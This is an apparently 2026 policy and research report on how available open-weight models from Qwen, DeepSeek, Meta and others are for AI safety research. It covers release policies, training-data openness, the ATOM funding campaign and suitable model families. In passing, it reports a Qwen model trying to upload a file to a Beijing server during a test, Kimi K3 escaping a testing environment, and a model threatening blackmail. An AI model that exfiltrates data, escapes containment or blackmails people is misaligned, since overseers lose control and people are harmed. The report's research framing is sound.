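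Misuse gave them other reasons. Ding and Anderson cite a CrowdStrike report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, said that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. In August, before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, a precaution that does not require weakening the model.

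A weakened model is a poor substitute for a frontier model when safety researchers study how capable hacking agents behave or whether a monitor would catch them. But if its weights are public, researchers can test whether filtering the training data works by fine-tuning the model on attack data and measuring how much it takes to restore its hacking skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data was a good compromise but that no method could eliminate the risk.

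### Will the releases last?

The Chinese government has political reasons to let the releases continue. Its draft describes open-source AI as something to encourage, and the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, including help for poorer countries. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with American attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands. It also argues that openness lets more people test models for safety, since testing takes far less computing power than training. Safety researchers make the same argument for open weights.

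Webster points out that Beijing already had the power to stop open releases and had not used it. Competition between developers also helps sustain the supply. When Alibaba closed its flagship model in the spring, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, so researchers had alternatives. These companies have different business models, and a commercial decision by one does not bind the others.

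A government decision would affect all of them at once, so the draft matters even though its terms are mild. Registration lets the ministry see which companies are exporting which models. The government could make automatic licences discretionary without changing the technical thresholds. Colville says it is unclear what the promised fast approval will mean in practice. The July talks and the legal experts' proposal show that some officials and advisers have considered much stricter limits, including keeping the most sensitive models in China.

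New small assistant models are the most likely to keep being released, because the draft barely affects them and developers benefit from their popularity. Base versions are less certain, since a company can withhold them without explanation and lose few customers. The largest reasoning models are the most at risk, from both commercial and political pressure. The promised Qwen4 models will be an early sign of whether the supply will continue, especially if Alibaba leaves out the sizes below 32B or publishes them without base versions.

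## What a model must offer to be fit for research

Researchers can test a probe with little more than a model's weights, but to learn why the model behaves as it does, they also need a record of how its developer trained it. Nine requirements cover most safety work: base weights, checkpoints from each training stage, training data, the post-training recipe, several sizes, a permissive licence, ability near the frontier, interpretability tools and stable archiving. If any one is missing, some experiments are impossible or too expensive for a small group.

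### Files that show how training changed the model

Base weights let researchers see what post-training did. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes a model's use of information it already represents. It compares the pretrained and final versions of six models from four developers, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Nobody outside Alibaba could run that comparison on Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version.

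Comparing two versions of a model doesn't reveal which stage of post-training caused a difference between them. To find out which one did, the same study used models from Ai2 and the Swiss project Apertus, which publish a checkpoint after each stage. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B allows an especially good test because three kinds of post-training start from the same base model. Two of them, one for reasoning and one for conversation, begin by training the model to imitate example answers. The third starts with reinforcement learning. A behaviour that appears after the first two but not the third probably comes from the imitated examples or from a later stage that only those two share.

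If researchers have a model's post-training recipe (the data, code and settings), they can leave out one part and train again. For instance, they could remove only the refusal examples and measure whether the model also becomes less honest. Ai2 publishes what researchers need to do this with Olmo 3. When a developer withholds its recipe, researchers can apply someone else's to the base model, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3 8B on Llama 3.1. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Tülu's checkpoints alongside Olmo's. The Tülu checkpoints show what Ai2's recipe does to Meta's base model, but not what Meta's own recipe did.

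Researchers need a model's training data to tell recall from reasoning. If a model threatens to blackmail a user, it may be repeating a story from its training data, and only a search of the training text could find it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists memorisation, concept learning and training dynamics among the subjects that fully open models have helped researchers study. Ettinger and colleagues say that researchers can also trace Olmo 3's chains of thought back to its training data.

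### Properties that make experiments practical

Researchers need a model family with several sizes to study how a behaviour changes with scale. Wu and Wei derived their formula for probe errors from seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Olmo 3 has only two, which is too few to test the formula. Ability near the frontier matters for studying behaviour such as Kimi K3's escape from a testing environment. Ready-made interpretability tools, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, make it practical to examine every layer of a model.

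The licence determines whether a laboratory can publish a model organism for others to test. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. They also warn that some developers fine-tune restrictively licensed models and release the results under an open licence, which the original terms do not allow. A group that receives a model organism therefore has to check the original model's licence too.

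Stable archiving lets someone repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* downloaded the default version of each checkpoint from Hugging Face. A model's owner can replace that version at any time, so the paper records a hash for each download to identify the exact weights.

### Tracing an evasion about Tiananmen Square

If Qwen3 8B avoids a question about the killings in Beijing in June 1989, the cause could be censored text in pretraining or Alibaba's post-training.

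The first step is to put the same questions to the base model and the assistant, and to count how many facts from an agreed list each one gives. Both should get the questions in the same question-and-answer layout, because Qwen3 32B censors itself less when it merely continues a text. A base model of similar size from another developer, such as Olmo 3 7B, serves as a reference. If *f* is the share of the facts that a model gives, the gap between the reference and the assistant splits into two parts:

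*f*(reference) − *f*(assistant) = [*f*(reference) − *f*(base)] + [*f*(base) − *f*(assistant)]

The first bracket estimates the effect of pretraining, and the second estimates the effect of post-training. If the shares were, hypothetically, 70% for the reference, 60% for the base model and 20% for the assistant, pretraining would account for 10 percentage points of the gap and post-training for 40. The first estimate is rougher because Olmo and Qwen also differ in how much Chinese text they were trained on.

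Going further takes files that few developers publish.

| File | What it would show | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained weights | Whether the weights themselves contain the evasion | Published | Published |
| Base weights | Whether the evasion came before post-training | Published | Published, as DeepSeek-V3's base |
| Checkpoints between stages | Which stage added it | Not published | Only R1-Zero |
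| Post-training examples | Whether the developer supplied approved answers | Not published | Not published |
| Pretraining text | Whether accounts of the event are missing or altered | Not published | Not published |

Even a clear result from the first step could be misleading for Qwen. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, so approved answers that Qwen2.5 learned in post-training may have entered Qwen3's base model. The formula would count those answers as an effect of pretraining, and researchers could correct the mistake only by searching the text. The 8B assistant also learned from a larger Qwen3 model. If the evasion came from that teacher, researchers would need the teacher's base version, which Alibaba has not released.

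DeepSeek's released models allow a cleaner comparison. R1-Zero and R1 started from the same base model, but R1-Zero had no political examples to imitate. If R1-Zero answered political questions as the base model does while R1 evaded them, R1's later training would be responsible for the evasion. The size of all three models makes this comparison difficult to run.

### Formal definitions of openness

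The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete training code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

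The FAQ in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* divides training data into four kinds. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on. They must say where to get data that is publicly viewable and data that is for sale. They need only describe in detail the data that they can't share, such as medical records. The definition itself is less explicit about the first kind, because it asks for a list of public data and where to find it, not for copies.

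White and colleagues sort releases into three classes according to which of 17 components the developer provides under suitable licences. The table compares their framework with the Open Source Initiative's definition and Ai2's practice.

| Standard | Training data | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | Detailed description, with sources | Required | Mentioned as an example |
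| Framework, Class III | Summary only | Not required | Recommended |
| Framework, Class II | Summary only | Required | Recommended |
| Framework, Class I | Full datasets, under any licence or none | Required | Required |
| Olmo 3 | Published in full | Published | Published |

Olmo follows the approach of Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each. The first *OLMo* release (2024) added detailed measurements from the training runs. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published both the pretraining text and the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text it was selected from, so researchers can study what Ai2 left out.

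The Open Source Initiative had practical reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, it argues that distributing large datasets across borders runs into privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets. It also argues that a requirement to publish everything would put open developers at a disadvantage to closed ones and confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. A rival wording, *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, would have required a freely obtainable copy of the training data, but version 1.0 of the definition does not include that requirement. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) describes data sharing as still contentious.

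The organisation also argues that people who modify a model do not usually need its original training data. That is true of most fine-tuning, but safety researchers often want to explain a model's behaviour, and the organisation acknowledges that training data is important for studying these systems. A description of the data detailed enough to build an equivalent of Qwen3 might not show which accounts of June 1989 the original was trained on. A list of web addresses would help only while the pages stayed online, and pages on censored topics are among the most likely to disappear.

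When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, Pythia and Olmo passed and Llama 2 failed. Class I of the Model Openness Framework is a better guide for research into what causes a model's behavior, because a model can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition even if researchers can't search all of its training text.

### Scores for Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama

None of the three families comes close to Class I. In the table, "partly" means the developer meets the requirement only for some models or in a limited form.

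| Requirement | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Partly: none for Qwen3 32B and 235B | Yes, for V3 | Yes, for most models |
| Checkpoints from each stage | No | Partly: R1-Zero | No |
| Training data | No | No | No |
| Post-training recipe | Partly: method but not data | Partly: method but not data | Partly: method but not data |
| Several sizes | Yes | Partly: small ones use other developers' bases | Partly: nothing between 8B and 70B in Llama 3 |
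| Permissive licence | Yes: Apache 2.0 | Yes: MIT | Partly: Meta's own terms |
| Ability near the frontier | Partly: Qwen4-Max is closed | Partly: behind the best closed models | No |
| Interpretability tools | Yes: Qwen-Scope | Partly: from outside groups | Partly: from outside groups |
| Stable archiving | Yes | Yes | Partly: users must accept Meta's terms first |

Qwen's published base versions include one mixture-of-experts model, the 30.5-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, according to Qwen's model card. Alibaba discloses much less about its training data. *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* lists broad types of pretraining text, such as textbooks and code, and marks the fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Meta is no more open about Llama and has routinely declined to say which data sources its engineers chose, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*.

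Alibaba has since released one of the smaller Qwen4 models it promised. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model has 35 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token and has an Apache 2.0 licence. The article does not mention a base version.

A model's nominal size can also be a poor guide to its research use. The new Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in its name, but its Hugging Face page counts 57 billion, apparently because the files include extra lookup tables and other components. At 16 bits per parameter these would take 114 GB, so the model would not fit on two 48 GB cards unless the tables stayed in ordinary memory. It also combines two newer forms of attention, so researchers may have to adapt tools written for standard models. Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may already have distorted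 Domingues and colleagues' results for that model.

### Documentation and ability

The best-documented models are usually not the most capable. Publishing training data exposes a developer to legal claims and helps its competitors. The companies with the most money for training have the most to lose from both. Documentation does not itself make a model weak. In Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 32B beat Qwen3 32B on the 2025 AIME, a math exam, by 78.1% to 70.9%, but scored lower on the science test GPQA, with 57.5% to Qwen's 67.3%. Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen was trained on. But no developer has published a fully open model on the scale of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

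Safety policies may widen the gap. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published conditions for releasing the weights of its future models, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company will assess each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes three levels:

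- A model that trails the strongest open models in a risk area can come out after routine checks.
- One that matches or beats them but trails the best closed models needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release it in stages.
- One that reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area needs proof of a sufficient safety margin. Without it, DeepSeek may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

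DeepSeek will test candidate models without the filters it uses on its own service. The policy does not close any existing model, and the company says it still values open weights for research and independent safety testing. But the models most useful for studying dangerous abilities will face the strictest conditions.

For some questions, researchers can use the most capable open-weight model to establish that a behaviour occurs, then look for its cause in a smaller, fully open model. This works only if the smaller model shows the behaviour too.

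### Whether weights are enough

Many safety researchers could reasonably consider most of the list optional. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors need only the weights. So do model organisms, because researchers add the fault themselves and already have the data that caused it. Someone building a monitor to detect whether a model is lying often doesn't need to know how it learned to lie. Testing a second model family also exposes many hidden quirks without access to training data.

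The study by Miller and colleagues seems to support this view, since none of the eight kinds of use it describes depends on the original training data. But they chose only model families whose developers had released weights without fully documenting the training data, so their sample could hardly have included an experiment that needs such data. They also did not study the value of other kinds of openness. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* makes the opposite claim, that final weights are not enough for many kinds of research, but it comes from a team that builds fully open models.

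On balance, weights are enough for most current work on detecting and controlling bad behaviour, though researchers studying post-training also need the base model. Work on preventing bad behaviour requires the training text as well. Researchers need it to test, for example, whether training on text about deceptive AI makes models more deceptive, or whether filtering out dangerous knowledge keeps a model safe.

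Small groups can now test such questions directly. At $2 per chip-hour, pretraining Ai2's smallest Olmicro model costs about $400, so a group could train one copy with a set of documents and one without it for about $800. Comparing the two would be a clean test of the documents' effect, though in a model that is probably too weak to deceive anyone.

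## Western open models and the campaign to fund them

Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, Nathan Lambert proposed that Americans build a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. He called this the American DeepSeek Project, and on 4 August he relaunched it as the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. The project is a campaign with a public list of supporters and doesn't train models. Lambert has since left Ai2, where he worked on Olmo, and writes in *Farewell Ai2* that he will keep trying to make the open-model world better coordinated.

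### The campaign's case

On its website, the ATOM Project asks for "multiple labs" in the United States that train open models on 10,000 or more leading processors. In August 2025, it originally recommended "at least one lab".

The main argument is that academics and small groups need open models for long-term research. They can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results, while closed companies put most of their resources into training their next model. If the best open models are Chinese, American researchers will build on Chinese work. Lambert also thought the lack of American competitors to Meta was a bigger problem than the weakness of Llama 4. He counted five strong open laboratories in China but only one American company.

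The campaign also cites fears about backdoors, insecure code and censorship, and compares cheap Chinese models to exports sold below cost. Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project* adds that fine-tuning a Chinese model, as the American company Perplexity did with R1, would not remove the deeper problems. Doubts about what a model learned during undisclosed training are a much stronger argument for fully open models than for American models in general.

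Neither text has a passage on AI safety research. The July essay comes closest where Lambert argues that corporations alone should not control how society limits misuse. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), the slides for his October 2026 guest lecture to a Harvard course on AI safety, lists safety among his reasons for building open models.

The campaign's demands still cover at least six of the nine requirements for safety research. It calls for leading models in many sizes, ideally with training data, intermediate checkpoints, base models, training code and permissive licences.

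The website lists 15 notable signatories, including Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Rudra's *Can America Catch Up?* also names Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as a supporter.

### What 10,000 processors would cost

The campaign's text gives no total. In July 2025 Lambert put the cost of his project at $100 million to $500 million over two years, most of it for computing. Slashdot quotes a press report in which he estimates that access to 10,000 top processors would cost at least $100 million. At Ai2's price of about $2 per chip-hour, running that many for a year would cost

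10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million

Two years would cost $350 million before salaries, which is within Lambert's range, but that would fund only one laboratory. Three laboratories would cost more than $1 billion.

Lambert wants this scale because he is aiming for models of 100 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, along with smaller related models. He thinks many small projects would each have too little computing power to produce a leading model. He also considers the $5 million often quoted for DeepSeek V3 misleading, because developing such a model costs far more. In *An Open Mindset*, a reply to Lambert, Recht (2025) recalls that people made similar claims in 2014, when Google won a major image-recognition contest and machine learning seemed to belong to the largest technology companies. The cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall, but the campaign wants to keep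 up with the best models, which keep improving.

Most safety researchers use models with 7B to 32B parameters, which cost much less to train than larger ones. Ai2 spent about $2.3 million of Olmo 3's $2.75 million cost on pretraining, judging by how many days each phase took. Training a 32B model on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did, would take about 6.5 times as much computing as Olmo 3's pretraining and cost about $15 million.

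Developers also pay for experiments that never become a model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes accounts for 82% of a training effort. At that share, the whole project would cost a little over $80 million, about a quarter of the cost of running 10,000 processors for two years. More training text would not guarantee a model as good as Qwen. A 32B model would meet most of the needs of people who build probes or model organisms, but it would not help researchers study the most advanced abilities.

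### Who has paid for what

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, between Lambert's two appeals. The plan encouraged open models and called for better access to computing for academics, but it didn't fund a model. Lambert, who had co-written Ai2's advice to the government on the plan, welcomed its tone. But he worried in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* that academics could be "left with a bunch of compute" and only outdated models to study. The ATOM text makes the same point about the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing, data and software.

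The table shows the main efforts that followed, or that came from outside the United States.

| Effort | Money or resources | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's open infrastructure for science | $152 million, of which Nvidia gave $77 million and the National Science Foundation the rest | Computing cluster running since May |
| Genesis-Science-1, by the US Department of Energy and Arcee AI | Arcee secures the computing, national laboratories supply data and expertise | Announced in July |
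| Apertus, Switzerland | Public supercomputers | 8B and 70B models, fully open, available since 2025 |
| Mila and Mozilla, Canada | $5 million from Mozilla and $1 million from the hardware company Hypertec, with government support | Announced in September, for software only |
| Reflection AI, United States | More than $2 billion, private | First open model still expected in August |

Ai2's grant dates from 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, $152 million would rent 10,000 processors for about ten months, but Ai2 says it designed the cluster for efficient use and sharing instead of raw scale. The money also supports models that work with images and video, such as Molmo 2, and has supported Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases needs about half as much training data as earlier models to match their performance. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, six months before the new cluster opened.

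According to Arcee AI (2026), Genesis-Science-1 is a more specialised project whose model will learn to do scientific computing work, such as modernising old code and running simulations. Its software will record each prompt, tool call and code change so that another scientist can inspect the run. Safety researchers who study agents could use these records if the project publishes them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This is closer to what safety researchers need than anything the American government has yet produced directly. In Canada, Mozilla and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, are instead building software that helps hospitals, charities and small companies run existing open models, which could make Qwen as easy to use as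 any Western model.

Private investors have spent much more than governments. Reflection AI's funding is more than ten times Ai2's grant. The company's *Frontier Open Intelligence* presents open models as a way to stop a few closed laboratories from controlling AI. In August 2026, however, Mint still expected Reflection AI to release its first open model later that year.

Other startups have moved faster. Arcee AI completed a 33-day pretraining run, Poolside released its Laguna models in April and July 2026, and Thinking Machines released Inkling in July. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that Arcee also published an early checkpoint of Trinity Large, saved before later stages of training shaped its behaviour. This is especially useful for research because such a checkpoint shows more clearly than a finished base model what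 a model learns from ordinary text.

### Meta's return

The largest American release came from Meta, which had no part in the public programmes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The model is larger than DeepSeek's V3 and so reaches the scale Lambert asked for, but it is open-weight rather than fully open, as he had wanted. No developer appears to have released a fully open model of that scale by December 2026, seven months before his two years run out.

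Small laboratories will struggle to use Muse Spark Open. Its weights take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits, enough to fill 34 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, and would need nine even at 4 bits. Groups with access to a large cluster can also fine-tune the model and train it with reinforcement learning, using software announced in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

Meta's terms are also stricter than DeepSeek's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, academic researchers can use the model for free, but companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement before they sell access to it. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

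### Which Western models suit safety research

A small group can choose from several model families as an alternative to Qwen. The table compares them on the requirements where they differ most and gives examples of safety work on each.

| Family | Base weights | Training data | Sizes | Licence | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Yes, with checkpoints from each stage | Published in full | 7B, 32B | Apache 2.0 | Li and colleagues on emergent misalignment |
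| Apertus (Switzerland) | Yes, with checkpoints | Published | 8B, 70B | Apache 2.0 | Moskvoretskii and colleagues on persona vectors |
| Gemma 3 and 4 (Google) | Yes | No | Several, up to 27B and 31B | Google's terms for Gemma 3, Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 | Domingues and colleagues on harmful fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | No | 20B, 120B | Apache 2.0 | Zeng and colleagues on steering traits |
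| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | Yes | Partly published | About 30B and larger | Nvidia's terms | Inflection AI and Alice on sycophancy |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | Yes | No | 3B, 8B, 14B | Apache 2.0 | Wu and Wei on probes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Unconfirmed | No | Small enough for a laptop | Meta's terms | Too new |

Olmo 3 is the best choice for anyone who wants to know where a model's behaviour came from. Its main weakness is that it comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B, and Ai2's tiny Olmicro models don't fill the gap between them. Apertus has the same kind of documentation and a similar gap in sizes. It is most useful as a check on Olmo because a different team trained it on different text, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study used it this way.

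Gemma suits interpretability best because Google has released autoencoders for Gemma 2 and then Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models. Researchers have to choose between Gemma 3, which has these tools, and Gemma 4, which is newer and has a better licence.

OpenAI's gpt-oss makes a good second family for studies of refusal and reasoning because its behaviour differs so much from Qwen's. But researchers can't compare it with a base model. It also came out in August 2025, and Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, lists no successor.

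Nvidia's Nemotron is the closest American equivalent to a large Chinese model family, with models in several sizes and regular updates. Lambert uses it as his main example of a family between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia releases much but not all of the training data. Its design could put off interpretability researchers, since it combines attention with another kind of layer that many existing tools do not handle.

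The published safety work on Nemotron 3 is also thin. Alice, a company that sells adversarial training data, reports that Inflection AI fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super to be less sycophantic and less likely to encourage unhealthy attachment, using conversations with more than 20 invented personas, some vulnerable and some manipulative. The model's "alignment score" rose by 30%, and it refused unnecessarily 1.6% of the time. Alice also reports that the Israeli company AI21 made Nemotron 3.5 Super VL more resistant to hijacking, by 41 points on Alice's measure. Alice announced these results in a press release and has a commercial interest in them, so they are better evidence that the models are easy to retrain than that the training makes them safe.

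Ministral 3 has the most convenient small sizes after Qwen and Gemma. Its general ability declined after fine-tuning in Domingues and colleagues' experiment, so researchers who fine-tune it should check for this.

Muse Glimmer is the hardest to judge. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes it as a group of models that Meta designed to run on a laptop, so most university groups have the hardware to use them. Whether they replace Llama 3.1 8B in research will depend on whether Meta publishes base versions and keeps updating the family.

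### Why researchers still choose Qwen

These families give researchers Western models to use, at least at the sizes that most laboratories need. Yet in early 2026 researchers used Qwen far more often than Gemma, Mistral or gpt-oss. Lambert's Harvard slides list seven open-weight releases or families that researchers have used. The first four, up to Llama 3, came from Meta, and the three since then are Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. His separate list of fully open models for research has no Chinese entries.

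Size explains why researchers left Llama, but not why they chose Qwen over Gemma 3, which also comes in several small sizes. Licences don't explain much either. Google's terms may have discouraged some groups from building on Gemma 3, but gpt-oss has the same licence as Qwen3 and few researchers used it as their only model. Gemma had the advantage in interpretability tools until Alibaba published its own in spring 2026. But only about a quarter of the papers Miller and colleagues examined studied a model's internals, so these tools could not have been the deciding factor for most researchers.

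Quality was a better reason to use Chinese models. Qwen3 was well ahead of Gemma 3 in Alibaba's own tests, and researchers studying reasoning in 2025 needed a small model that was good at maths. The gap has since narrowed. Olmo 3.1 32B now comes close to Qwen3 32B, and according to the ATOM website, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 matches or surpasses Chinese models of its size.

Papers from early 2026 often report experiments that began in 2025, before Olmo 3 or Gemma 4 existed. By the time those models were released, many groups had code and earlier results tied to Qwen, which can give them a reason to keep using it even after their original reason for choosing it no longer applies.

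Researchers also need to know that a model family will continue. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers can't plan around them. The record since 2025 supports this for Meta, which went about sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, and so far for OpenAI. It fits Google and Nvidia less well, since both have released new generations. Alibaba released Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 within about a year and a half, so someone starting a long project could reasonably expect another.

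Qwen's quality and range of sizes were good reasons to choose it for projects that began in 2025. For a project starting now, the case for Qwen depends more on earlier code and results. No Western family yet combines Qwen's range of sizes, Olmo's documentation and Gemma's tools, so a group that switches has to choose which of these to give up.

### Objections to paying for open models

Governments could instead spend the money on access to closed models. The best closed models are well ahead of the open ones, and the most worrying abilities usually appear in them first. Universities can also rent them today, without waiting for a new laboratory. But researchers would still lack the activations, and they would lose access when the contract ended, whereas a published model remains available. Paying for access is therefore better for studying how the most capable systems behave, but poor for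 studying how training produces a behaviour or for work that other laboratories need to repeat on the same weights.

Some proposals would make closed companies share more without a large public grant. Sequoia wants them to sell approved Western companies the right to train on their models' outputs, which their terms now forbid. The Manhattan Institute proposes relief from competition law so that the companies can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That would give safety researchers a steadier supply of models, but not necessarily the training data. The plan would also depend on Congress and on companies that keep even their older models closed.

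Another objection is that taxpayers would be spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars when researchers can already download Qwen for free. This is a strong objection to funding one more open-weight model with secret training data, because Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral already offer those for free. It is much weaker against a fully open model, which neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek offers. A publicly funded family of models would also protect research if Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs, and researchers could use it in federal contract work if Congress extended the DeepSeek ban to Qwen.

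Many people who make the case for American open models stand to gain from them. Nvidia sells the processors that the campaign wants laboratories to buy, and one of its research directors signed the appeal. Nvidia also paid half of Ai2's grant and has invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines. Ai2's chief executive also signed. Bill Gurley, a signatory and a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, said in Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (2026), "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Investors who own companies that buy AI services would benefit from cheaper models. Lambert's own slides list investors protecting their portfolio companies among the supporters of openness.

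These interests are a reason to check the numbers. a16z, another investment firm, writes that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Dunivin's count of scientific papers, which has no obvious commercial motive, also puts Chinese models in the lead, so the basic claim does not depend on the investors. The investors' influence matters more for the size of the request. A cluster of 10,000 processors serves companies that want to compete with DeepSeek, while safety researchers would get most of what they need from a project that costs about a quarter as much.

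Safety is another objection to the larger request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that people could misuse open models for cyber or biological attacks, according to Mint. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but refusals are easy to remove from open models regardless. Lambert's July plan partly answers the objection. He wanted fully open models in 2027 to match the best models of 2025, which would add little to what attackers can already download from Chinese developers. That answer does not cover the campaign's later demand for open models at the frontier of performance.
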